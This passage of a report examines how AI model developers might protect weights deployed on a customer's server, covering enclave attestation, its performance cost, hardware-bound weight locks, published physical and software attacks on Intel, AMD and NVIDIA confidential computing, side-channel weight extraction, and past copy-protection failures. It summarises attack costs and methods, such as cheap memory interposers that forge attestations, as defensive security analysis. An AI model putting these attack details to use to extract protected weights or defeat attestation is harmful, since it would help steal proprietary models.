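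There is a commercial reason for NVIDIA's approach. *Primary Roles* lists the serving code among the things a developer wants to protect, and a developer that has found a faster way to run its model may not want to show it to customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a generic loader that contains no secrets, so the developer would lose much less by disclosing it.

For the bank, the shared-code design is clearly better. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a malicious program from the developer, flaws in the serving code, or a program that logs customers' requests. The bank can limit the damage by controlling the server's network connections, but it can't confirm from a measurement alone that the program never stores a loan file. If the developer won't show the bank its code, a reasonable compromise would be to have an outside reviewer sign a confidentiality agreement, check the source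 and reproduce the build. WCM does not solve this problem either, because the manifest requires two signatures and neither is the customer's.

### What the protection costs in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this protection slows a model down. They ran each workload with the protection on and with it off, using the same server with eight B200 GPUs, the same disks and the same model files. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from a small slowdown. NVIDIA has the same interest, and advertises 98 per cent of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Asad and Grunseid's best results are close to that, but they also published much worse ones.

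| Workload | GPUs | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on standard serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B on patched software | 1 | Usually about 1% less output, 6.5% in the worst case |
| MiniMax-M2.7, writing 2,048 tokens per answer | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| The same model and task | 8 | About 3% less output |
| The same model, writing 256 tokens per answer | 8 | 14% less output |
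| Training a 41-billion-weight model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | Each step takes 13% longer |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | Each step takes 24% longer |

With the enclave's protection on, the GPUs do arithmetic at almost full speed and use no extra power. The delays come from encrypting the data that moves between the CPU and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

Each time the CPU gives a GPU a task, the command crosses an encrypted channel. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds with the protection off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of 12.25. If the software sends *n* commands in each step, the extra time per step is about

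*t* = *n* × 12.25 microseconds

where a step produces the next token for every request in progress. In a test with the popular serving program vLLM, *n* was about 185, which gives 2.27 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51, so output fell by a third. The remedy is to record a sequence of commands in advance and send it as one. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

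The loss of up to 39 per cent occurred in SGLang, another serving program, and had a different cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. With the protection on, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. At 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 11,137 tokens a second to 6,805. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated the loss by moving the copying to a separate worker, although the patched result in the table is for a different model. The fix was not yet standard in June 2026, so a bank that installed ordinary serving software could lose a third of its capacity until someone found the cause.

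Better software can't eliminate the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, but it can reduce the traffic. MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much performance to encryption on four GPUs as on eight, and still produced 94 per cent as much output. The traffic causes the most delay while the model reads its input. Longer answers spread that delay over more tokens, so encryption slows short answers proportionally more.

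This matters for the bank, whose model would read long loan files and might write only a paragraph about each. The closest tests used inputs of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and answers of 256 tokens. MiniMax-M2.7 lost between 9 and 14.5 per cent, with the largest loss on the longest input. Qwen3.5-397B, running in an arrangement that needs less traffic between GPUs, lost 11 per cent on the shortest inputs and only 2 per cent on the longest. Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to the arrangement, but the two tests also used different models and numbers of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid had also switched off some optimisations, so a well-tuned server might do better. Until the bank has tested its own workload, it should still plan for a loss of perhaps 10 per cent rather than rely on the headline figure of 1 to 3 per cent.

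Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results. The study's summary gives a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent, but that range leaves out the larger 8-bit figure in the table. The 8-bit calculations finish sooner, so the encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of each step.

Loading the model is also slower. In one test, data moved from the CPU to a GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second with the protection and 51.6 without it. If a model with a trillion one-byte weights were split evenly over eight GPUs, each would hold 125 gigabytes. Loading it at those speeds would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4, a minor delay for a server that stays on for weeks. This assumes that the GPUs load in parallel and the disks keep up.

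Asad and Grunseid assumed the enclave was secure and measured only its effect on performance. They tested only one server and did not measure the time needed for attestation or starting the enclave. A model spread over several servers would probably lose more performance, because the protection blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs and the network.

### Which accelerators support it

Of the accelerators that American developers commonly use, NVIDIA's have the clearest support for confidential computing. That support covers the older H100 and now the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the B300 in the bank's server. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Dell and SpaceXAI using it on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary model weights. The server's CPU must also support confidential computing, through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

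A chip may support the feature without anyone having tested the full procedure on a particular server. The example in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs in a Dell server with AMD processors. Software from the security company Fortanix checks the attestation and releases the key. The bank has a different server, so it should ask for a test on that server model.

The evidence that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips lack an equivalent comes from elsiejang1's survey, which is weaker evidence than a statement from either maker would be. A developer considering those chips should ask whether the accelerator itself can sign a report that an outsider can check.

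An accelerator without its own enclave can still have some protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching it to an enclave on the CPU and using hardware controls so that only the enclave can reach it. They warn that this is "not airtight", because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The developer could learn from the CPU's attestation which program was sending the weights, but would need some other assurance about the chip receiving them.

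Outsiders have trouble examining even NVIDIA's version, because it is proprietary and lacks public specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct how it works on the H100's generation of GPUs from scattered documents and experiments. The bank and the developer can check the GPU's signature themselves, but they have to trust much of the design behind it.

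## Tying weights to the behaviour of a particular chip

An enclave lock needs a broker to send the bank's server a key. A developer could do without the broker by altering the weights to work properly only on hardware with certain characteristics. If a thief copied the weights to other machines, the model would run badly or not at all.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) named this approach and tested several versions of it. Other researchers had already tied neural networks to secret keys in special chips, but this paper mostly looks for locks that use ordinary differences between chips. It distinguishes soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware, from hard locks, which make it useless there. It assumes an attacker who has the altered weights but no access to an authorised machine. That assumption fits a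 thief who intercepts the file on its way to the bank, but not the bank's administrators, who have both.

### Soft locks

Companies often shrink a trained model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the model's sparsity. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. Chips differ in which of these methods they speed up. Of the ten accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared, only two supported 4-bit whole numbers.

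A soft lock is a short round of extra training (fine-tuning) that ruins the model in one form and preserves it in another. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. The lock replaces the usual loss with

*L*_lock = *L*(*f*_a(*x*), *y*) + λ (ε − *L*(*f*_u(*x*), *y*))²

where *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer, *f*_a is the model in its authorised form and *f*_u is the model in an unauthorised form. The first term keeps the authorised form accurate. The second is smallest when the unauthorised form's loss equals ε, a deliberately bad target, and λ sets how much this matters. Clifford and colleagues used λ = 1 and ε = 5. If *L* is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a loss of 5 means giving the right answer a probability of about 0.7 per cent.

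The table shows their results for ResNet18, a small image classifier.

| Authorised form | Unauthorised form | Accuracy when authorised | Accuracy when unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5% of weights set to zero | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Full model | 50% of weights set to zero | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 32-bit decimals | 8-bit decimals | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 16-bit decimals | 8-bit whole numbers | 0.90 | 0.28 |
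| 8-bit whole numbers | 8-bit decimals | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The pruning tests used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so an accuracy of 0.10 is no better than guessing. Setting half the weights to zero lowered the model's accuracy by 0.06 without the lock and by 0.83 with it.

The training failed to lock the model to one of the two 8-bit formats, and it roughly halved the accuracy of the authorised form too. This failure matters because the lock in the last row would have come closest to tying a model to one maker's chips. In the other rows the authorised form is the larger or more precise one, which a thief could run on almost any GPU with enough memory. Those locks deny the thief a smaller or less precise version of the model but don't confine it to particular hardware.

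A developer could also distribute the model in a format that its own chips have fast circuits for, so that chips without those circuits have to imitate them and run more slowly. Clifford and colleagues measured this slowdown on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. A GPU processed 3,505 tokens of input a second with its 8-bit circuits, and 1,865 when it imitated them with 32-bit arithmetic. Their sparsity test also showed a roughly twofold slowdown, but with 99.5 per cent of the weights set to zero. The slowdown would probably be smaller at more usual levels of pruning. Even needing twice as many GPUs might not deter a thief who had avoided the whole cost of training a large model.

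An attacker can also try to remove the lock by retraining. When Clifford and colleagues retrained the image models locked at 50 per cent sparsity, most of the accuracy came back after about five epochs, or passes through the training data, whereas applying the lock had taken 25. Models locked at 5 or 25 per cent did not fully recover. Retraining requires suitable data, which the attacker may not have. Adding random noise to the weights requires no data and less computation, and it restored much of the accuracy in some set-ups and hardly any in others.

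### Hard locks and device fingerprints

A hard lock uses a measurable property of the chip, called a device fingerprint, as a key. The developer scrambles the weights *W* with the fingerprint *F* and distributes only the result, *W′* = *T*(*W*, *F*). The authorised machine measures its fingerprint and reverses the scrambling when it loads the model.

One candidate is a clock fingerprint. A short program makes the GPU add numbers repeatedly and counts how many clock cycles this takes. Clifford and colleagues write the count as five hexadecimal digits of four bits each, so it contains at most 20 bits of information. That allows

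2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possible keys, which is a very small number in cryptography. On their test model, trying one key took 1.3 seconds of processor time with the most secure kind of scrambling. Trying them all would take about 16 days on one processor, or under four hours on a hundred.

The scrambling method makes each guess at the key slower to check. With plain encryption, a wrong key produces evenly distributed random bytes, which the attacker can see at once aren't weights. Clifford and colleagues reshape the weights before encrypting them, so that even a wrong key produces plausible numbers and the attacker has to run the model to find out whether the key is right. This check takes longer for larger models. If each guess took a minute, a full search would take two years on one machine, but only about a week on a hundred.

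The attacker wouldn't need to try every key. Apart from those of two older GPUs, all the clock fingerprints that Clifford and colleagues published lie between 259,708 and 313,438, a range of about 54,000 values. Trying them all at 1.3 seconds each would take about 19 hours on one processor. Some GPU models also share a fingerprint, for example the RTX 3090 gaming card and the RTX A6000 workstation card. The easiest attack is probably to buy or rent a GPU of the right type and measure its fingerprint.

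A routine software update could also lock the bank out of the model, because a chip's clock fingerprint can change with the software. An H100 gave one value with older versions of NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit and the PyTorch AI library, and a different one with newer versions. The model would be unreadable until the bank went back to the old software or the developer sent a new file.

Clifford and colleagues also tried using rounding errors as a fingerprint, because GPUs can differ slightly in the last digits of a long calculation. The program turns the errors into a 256-bit code, which despite its length is only as hard to guess as the errors themselves. GPUs of the same model with the same software gave the same code, so here too anyone who owns one can get the key.

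A physically unclonable function (PUF) is much harder to guess. It is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations that even the chip's maker cannot reproduce. When a GPU powers up, for example, some of its memory cells settle at 0 and others at 1, in a pattern unique to that chip. The pattern can supply more than 256 bits, too many for an attacker to try every possible key. Having another GPU of the same model would not help, because its pattern would be different. Some cells settle differently between startups, so the machine needs error correction to get a stable key. On a 2025 poster, Clifford and colleagues noted that the method depends on firmware support that is currently missing.

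A PUF would also make hardware failures harder to recover from. If the lock combined the fingerprints of all eight GPUs in the bank's server, replacing any one of them would make the bank's copy of the weights unreadable. The developer would have to prepare a new copy for the repaired server.

Even a perfect fingerprint protects only the stored file, because the bank's administrators could still copy the unscrambled weights from memory. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware and state that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security". They offer the locks as an addition to encryption and enclaves.

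Their models were also small. They tested hard locks only on ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights, and soft locks on models of up to about 110 million, apart from the speed test on OPT-2.7B. The largest commercial models are thousands of times bigger, so the locks may behave differently on them.

### Hardware-protected neural networks

Some designs build the key into the calculation, so that the correct weights never appear in memory. The hardware-protected neural network (HPNN), which Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed in 2020, does this by flipping signs. A neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z*. For each protected neuron, the chip holds a secret bit *k*, either 0 or 1, and computes

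*z′* = (−1)ᵏ *z*

before passing the result on. The developer trains the model with these flips in place. On a chip without the key, some signs are wrong and the errors spread through the rest of the network.

This works much less well on language models. In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied HPNN to four models with 4 to 8 billion weights and found that wrong keys usually reduced performance only slightly. Large models have a lot of redundancy, so changing a few neurons at random makes little difference. An attacker who could compare the locked model's answers with those of an authorised copy could also work out the key. On one of the 4-billion-weight models, this attack sometimes recovered every bit of the key.

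Li and colleagues' own design, LLA, concentrates on the few neurons that produce unusually large values, since these have an outsized effect on the answers. It also shuffles values instead of flipping their signs. If a layer normally computes *y* = *uW*, where *u* is a list of intermediate values, the developer stores *W′* = *K*ᵀ*W*, with *K* a secret shuffle and *K*ᵀ its reverse. A small module in the authorised chip applies *K* to *u*, and the two shuffles cancel:

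(*uK*)(*K*ᵀ*W*) = *uW*

Another step mixes the large values together, so an attacker can't restore most of the performance by finding just a few positions. The added computation was under 0.1 per cent with a 7,168-bit key.

Wrong keys made all four models unusable. Attacks on the smallest key restored up to 86 per cent of the protected neurons to their original positions, but attacks on the largest key restored no more than 38 per cent. Each attack ran for at most two hours on a single GPU, so a well-funded attacker might do better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could train a replacement for the whole protected part of the network. They also assume that nobody can read the key or run unauthorised models on the locked chip. Their experiments ran on an ordinary workstation, so a developer would still have to persuade a chip maker to add the module.

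A different approach puts the key in the model's input. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to answer correctly only when the picture contains a pattern derived from a device's fingerprint. They trained the classifiers on random wrong labels for pictures without the pattern. ResNet18 scored 94.13 per cent on CIFAR10 with the pattern and 6.02 per cent without it, which is worse than guessing.

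Yang and colleagues then attacked their own lock by searching for any pattern that restored the accuracy, and the first version of the lock failed. They strengthened it by adding random noise to the images during training and taking a vote among the model's predictions for many noisy copies of each input. After that, the attack reached only 9.25 per cent accuracy. But an administrator who saw the pattern on the authorised machine could presumably add it to images on any other machine. They also tested the lock only on small image models.

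### Encrypted weight streaming

Readable weights in memory are an especially serious problem on edge devices, such as cars and medical instruments, because their owners can open them up. In many of these devices, the main processor and the AI processor share the same memory. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) found three models' weights in the memory of NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for such devices, and copied every byte. This required ordinary administrator rights but no software flaw.

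Naskar's Tessera design keeps a model's weights encrypted in shared memory. Each chip has its own private key, fixed during manufacture. The developer encrypts the model's key so that only that chip can decrypt it, and only for an approved application. A small circuit then decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as they enter the AI processor's internal memory, which the main processor cannot read.

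Decryption normally has to wait for the data. Tessera avoids the wait by combining the model's key *k* with the data's memory address to make a string of random-looking bits, *S*, while the data is still in transit. When the encrypted weights *C* arrive, the circuit recovers the originals by flipping the bits that *S* marks:

*M* = *C* ⊕ *S*

On the Jetson, making *S* took 16.8 nanoseconds and fetching the data took 43.2, so *S* would be ready before the data arrived. Naskar projects that Tessera would keep 98.4 per cent of the memory's normal speed. The figure is calculated from measurements of ordinary processors, because nobody has yet built the circuit.

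The design hides the weights but does not detect changes to them. Flipping a bit of *C* flips the same bit of *M*, so an attacker who can write to memory could damage the model or perhaps steer it towards particular mistakes. Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before production. His analysis does not cover attackers who cut open the chip, disturb its power supply to cause errors, or infer the key from its power use.

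### Weights fixed in silicon

A chip maker can also build the weights into the circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) treats this as the far end of a range that begins with encrypted weights in an enclave, and describes the result as a physical moat around the model.

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has made such a chip, mainly for speed. Its co-founder, Bajic, announced in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 chip contained Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published Meta model with 8 billion weights, and produced 17,000 tokens a second for each user. He admitted that storing most of the weights in very few bits each had made the answers somewhat worse.

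AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and add the technology to its plans for AI accelerators. 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD completed the purchase on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

A finished Taalas chip can run only the model it was built for. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), a new model requires changes to only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and Taalas says it can prepare a new design in about two months. The company's second chip, HC2, is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. A trillion-weight model, if it could be split across such chips, would need about 50 of them. HC1 accepts small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, which allow limited changes, but correcting a serious fault could mean replacing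 the chip.

If the model came in this form, the bank's administrators would have no weight file to copy. A specialist laboratory might still be able to recover the weights by stripping the chip and photographing its layers, though this would be laborious with billions of weights. Stealing the chip would be easier, and unlike an encrypted disk, it would contain a working model. Unless the developer added a separate lock, a thief or the bank could run the model without a key or the developer's permission for as long as the chip lasted.

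## Judging how well a lock will hold

All of these locks depend on assumptions about the attacker. Clifford and colleagues assumed a thief who had no access to an authorised machine, and AMD designed its enclaves on the assumption that the host won't attack the hardware. Before relying on a lock, the developer in the bank example should decide whom it needs to keep out and estimate how much access, money and time that person would have.

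### Naming the attacker

| Attacker | Access to the bank's server | Resources | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder with a stolen administrator password | Software only, from a distance | Modest, and only until somebody notices | The enclave |
| A technician at the bank | Software, and short periods alone with the open machine | A few thousand dollars and months of opportunity | The enclave, colleagues, cameras and the fear of prison |
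| The bank's management | Everything, for as long as the bank owns the server | Millions of dollars and hired specialists | The enclave, the contract and the bank's reputation |
| A government that can compel the bank | Everything, including taking the chips to a laboratory | Close to unlimited | The enclave, and the developer's option not to sell in that country |

The RAND report on securing model weights grades attackers in a similar way. Its lowest grade is one capable person with several days and up to $1,000. Its highest is a state's top-priority operation, with years to work and up to $1 billion. Calling a lock "secure" without naming an attacker tells the developer very little, because a lock that is excellent against the lowest grade can be nearly useless against the highest.

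The developer also needs to know whether a successful attack on one machine would help against others. A secret that only that machine uses won't help the attacker elsewhere, but one that key brokers everywhere accept can be used against other developers and other models. This difference hardly matters for the first model to leak, because one readable copy gives the attacker the whole model, but it matters a great deal for that developer's next model and for everyone else who relies on the same chips.

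### The 2025 attacks on enclaves

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that required someone to open a server and attach a small device. The device for the first, Battering RAM, cost less than €50. KU Leuven, which developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, said it worked against both Intel's and AMD's protection and left no trace. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked Intel's SGX, an older kind of enclave that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

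The third attack, TEE.fail, extended WireTap to the DDR5 memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes equipment that a hobbyist could build from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000.

The most serious result was that attestations could be forged. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. With that key they could sign a false report for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check by presenting an attestation from a different computer, then ran AI workloads without any protection. A key broker that relied on those signatures alone would have sent an ordinary server the key to the weights.

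One of their targets, the blockchain Secret Network, shows how sharing a secret makes a break worse. Its currency was worth about $57 million, and every computer that ran the network held the same master key in its enclave. Extracting a key from one computer was enough to get the master key and read the whole network's confidential data. A developer with many customers should therefore encrypt each customer's copy of the weights under a different key, although this can't stop a thief who decrypts one copy from using it.

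The chip makers did not dispute the results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its Xeon 6 server processors among those affected and repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Arm had also taken this position when the Battering RAM researchers contacted it. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not repair the memory encryption in existing chips.

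The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) answered in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers can point to technical documents that excluded these attacks years earlier, and Asad and colleagues think the new results confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. But vendors also sell enclaves as protection from the company that runs the machine, and a customer who took that literally would expect protection from the company's technicians.

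### New attacks and fixes in 2026

Physical attacks became cheaper and easier to carry out in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device whose parts cost $159, not counting labour or research. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install it and can do the rest remotely. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the device does not slow the memory, which makes it harder to notice.

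On Intel's TDX, the kind of enclave that protects a virtual machine, the DDRop team read protected memory and made a machine running software of their choice pass attestation as a trusted one. TDX has an optional mode with stronger memory checks. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team demonstrated reading other machines' memory only in the default mode. The forged attestation, which is the part that would deceive a key broker, works in both modes.

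Other attacks use only software and need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows that whoever controls the hypervisor on an AMD server can read and change an enclave's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another such attack, which leaks data from AMD's protected virtual machines. At the bank, an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password could control the hypervisor, so these attacks weaken the lock against the attacker it should be best at stopping.

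Chip makers can often repair software flaws, however. In August, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for several flaws in TDX as part of a routine round of fixes. After such an update, the key broker can refuse any machine that still reports the old firmware. The lock is weak from the time an attacker finds a flaw until the broker changes its rules. But no update will repair the weakness behind TEE.fail in chips that Intel has already sold.

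Some attacks endanger the customer's data rather than the weights. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built a tool, TDXRay, that lets the host of an Intel server reconstruct the questions users send to a language model in an enclave. Protecting the GPU doesn't help, because the leak occurs on the main processor before the model runs. The researchers informed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies in November 2025, and showed that rewriting one part of the serving software would prevent the leak with acceptable overhead. AMD classes the techniques as known behaviour outside its threat model (*TDXRay*). The bank has no reason to spy on its own questions, but it should ask about this attack if it ever rents a locked server in somebody else's cloud.

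A study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden also found a weakness in how software connects to enclaves. It examined seven ways to tie an attestation to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp was among the systems affected. The weakness arises because attestation identifies the software but not where the machine is or who has been tampering with it.

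### When the customer holds the machine

The physical attacks require control of the server's software and a chance to open its case. In a large public cloud, few people have both. An outsider would have to get past the guards, and a dishonest technician might not know which of thousands of servers held the model.

The bank meets both conditions on the day the server arrives. It administers the machine, keeps it in its own building and can spend years on an attack. If the bank's management decided to steal the weights, the enclave would probably not stop them. A thousand dollars of equipment is trivial next to a model that may have cost hundreds of millions to train. The bank would also need skilled people willing to help and keep quiet.

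The lock still makes theft harder to excuse. On an ordinary server, one administrator could copy the weights in an afternoon and might later call it a routine backup. Stealing them from the enclave requires attaching a purpose-built device to the server or knowingly exploiting a security flaw. Nobody does either by accident, which would help the developer prove bad faith in court. If the bank fears courts and regulators, the lock and the contract therefore protect the weights better together than either does alone. They would do much less against a government that had ordered the bank to cooperate.

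A thief with a forged attestation could work without the bank's server, using a copy of the encrypted file and a way to send requests in the bank's name. The developer can reduce this risk by having the broker keep a list of the particular processors installed at the bank and refuse all others. A signing key from another machine would then not work. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were adopting such lists, along with checks that a server is in a known data centre. Neither measure protects against the bank itself, because its processor is on the list.

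### Extracting the weights without the key

An attacker who can't get the key might try to work out the weights by measuring the chip while it runs. In power analysis, the attacker records the chip's power use many times while it processes known inputs, then uses statistics to infer the secret numbers. The method has a long record of success against encryption keys, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) found that it works far less well on neural networks.

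A simulated attacker was given perfect, noise-free recordings, which no real attacker would have. This attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to find a key for AES, the standard cipher, but could need more than 150,000 to find the exact weights of even a simple network. One reason is that computers store weights with limited precision, so different weights can produce identical results. The other is that a network discards information as it works, so the data in its later layers varies less and gives the attacker less to compare.

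A thief may settle for an approximate copy that works about as well as the original, which is easier to get than an exact one. Copying an eight-layer image model this way took 5,000 recordings, and copying an eleven-layer one took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the study's count, 200,000 were not enough. The number needed grew exponentially with depth. A little noise could multiply it by a hundred, and at realistic noise levels the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

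These results came from simulations of small image models, so they don't prove that a large language model is safe. Three of the same researchers also contributed to a more successful attack. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from a two-layer network running on a real GPU, in a small NVIDIA computer, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals with a probe placed next to it. They also picked up signals from a graphics card running a language model a metre away, behind glass, but their work on extracting that model's weights was only exploratory. They point out that an attacker may not need every weight, because if a company has adapted a published model by training a small set of additional weights, only those are secret.

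Attackers may also be able to extract model weights by watching encrypted memory. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that did this. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's newer processors hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access can still observe it.

The lock on the bank's server depends on a few short cipher keys, and a thief who gets one of them can decrypt a trillion weights without inferring any. The weights themselves are hard to infer through power analysis because there are so many of them and they behave unlike a cipher key, but that difficulty doesn't protect the keys. The power-analysis results are more useful for judging a lock with no short key to steal, such as a chip with the weights built into its circuits.

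### Physical defences

The simplest defence is to put the server where an attacker can't be alone with it. The developer could require a locked cage with cameras, or have its own staff present whenever somebody opens the machine. A guarded data centre run by a third company would be even safer. But the bank wanted its loan files to stay in its own building, so it may have already ruled out the location that best protects the weights.

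A tamper-evident case shows that somebody has opened it. That deters people who expect an inspection, but it doesn't recover stolen weights. A tamper-responding case erases the keys when it detects an intrusion. Banks already use such cases for hardware security modules, the small sealed computers that hold payment keys. An eight-GPU server is much harder to seal because it draws more than ten kilowatts, needs constant cooling and has parts that fail. Replacing a faulty memory module would require the developer's cooperation, and a false alarm would stop the model.

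Chip makers could also improve the encryption. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's early enclaves on personal computers used a stronger method to protect up to 512 megabytes of memory. Servers need to protect up to a terabyte, and to make that practical Intel gave up some of the safeguards that would have blocked these attacks. Using the stronger method on that much memory is still a research problem. AMD has blocked one narrower type of physical attack with a check that runs when the server starts, and the attestation includes whether the check ran.

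Chip makers seem to be starting to take physical attacks more seriously. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was building protection into the silicon against attacks on the back of the chip. The report appears to concern AMD's reprogrammable Versal chips, not the processors in AI servers. As recently as February, AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) responded to an attack on older reprogrammable chips by advising owners to keep their sites secure and their systems closed. Even if a better server chip appears soon, existing ones will stay in use for years. Intel has said it will drop SGX after its next generation of server chips, yet it will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

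GPU memory is another gap. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's confidential computing controls which software can read that memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Someone able to probe the memory directly could read them. This should be harder than tapping main memory, because a data-centre GPU's memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, while main memory comes on removable modules. CloakLM shuffles the weights around in memory so that a raw copy is difficult to reassemble. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the shuffling does not protect against an attacker who controls the host's operating system.

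### The record of copy protection

Locks on AI models are only a few years old, but film studios and console makers have faced a similar problem for decades. They sell a customer a machine that contains secrets and then try to stop the customer from extracting them.

DVDs went on sale in 1996 with an encryption system called CSS. Each licensed player had one of about 400 player keys, and each disc carried its own key, encrypted once for every player key. If a player's key leaked, the studios could leave it off future discs. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. They had obtained a key from a software player made by Xing, which had hidden it poorly. Revoking that key would have achieved little, because within weeks the programmer Frank Stevenson showed that CSS and its 40-bit keys were weak enough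 for a home computer to work out the other player keys. The studios couldn't replace the cipher without making millions of players useless.

The designers of the next system, AACS, learned from this and protected both Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD with a modern cipher and a much better way to revoke keys. Attackers got keys from the players without breaking the cipher. In December 2006 a programmer calling himself muslix64 published a tool that relied on keys exposed by a software player, and in February 2007 others found a key that worked on every disc then on sale. The licensing body revoked the affected players' keys that spring, and users had to install updates to keep watching new films. A key for the replacement discs appeared online in May, days before those discs reached the shops.

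Ultra HD Blu-ray later relied on SGX for playback on PCs, until Intel dropped SGX from its PC chips. Van Schaik and colleagues (2022), in *SGX.fail*, studied PowerDVD, a program licensed to play these discs. Its maker could in principle revoke access for computers with known SGX flaws, but doing so would have locked out honest customers, many of whom had no update to install or had not installed it. A developer with hundreds of locked servers in the field would face the same choice after every new flaw.

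HDCP, which Intel designed to encrypt video on its way from a player to a screen, failed more completely. A central authority had a secret table of numbers, *M*, and used it to calculate the secret keys of each device, *s*, from that device's public identifier, *v*:

*s* = *Mv*

The calculation is linear, so anyone who collected the keys of about 40 suitable devices could solve for *M*, as Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in 2001. Another cryptographer, Niels Ferguson, said he had also broken HDCP but withheld the details for fear of the US law against breaking digital locks. The industry kept the design. In September 2010 somebody posted the master table online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could then generate valid keys for devices that had never existed, so revoking individual keys became pointless. Forged attestations have a similar but milder effect, because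 the chip maker can still revoke the leaked signing key if it learns which one it is.

Some systems lasted much longer. The Super Audio CD, a high-quality music disc launched in 1999, resisted copying until 2011, when enthusiasts found they could extract the music with early PlayStation 3 consoles. Few people had wanted to copy the discs, which may explain much of that success. Microsoft's Xbox One is a better example, because plenty of people wanted free games. It went on sale in 2013 and lasted more than ten years without a public break that allowed piracy. One of its designers, Tony Chen, said in a 2019 talk that the team treated the owner as the attacker and wanted any physical attack to cost more than about ten games, or $600. Microsoft controlled both the hardware and software, and could update consoles over the internet. It also let owners run their own programs in a separate mode,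 which removed one motive for breaking in.

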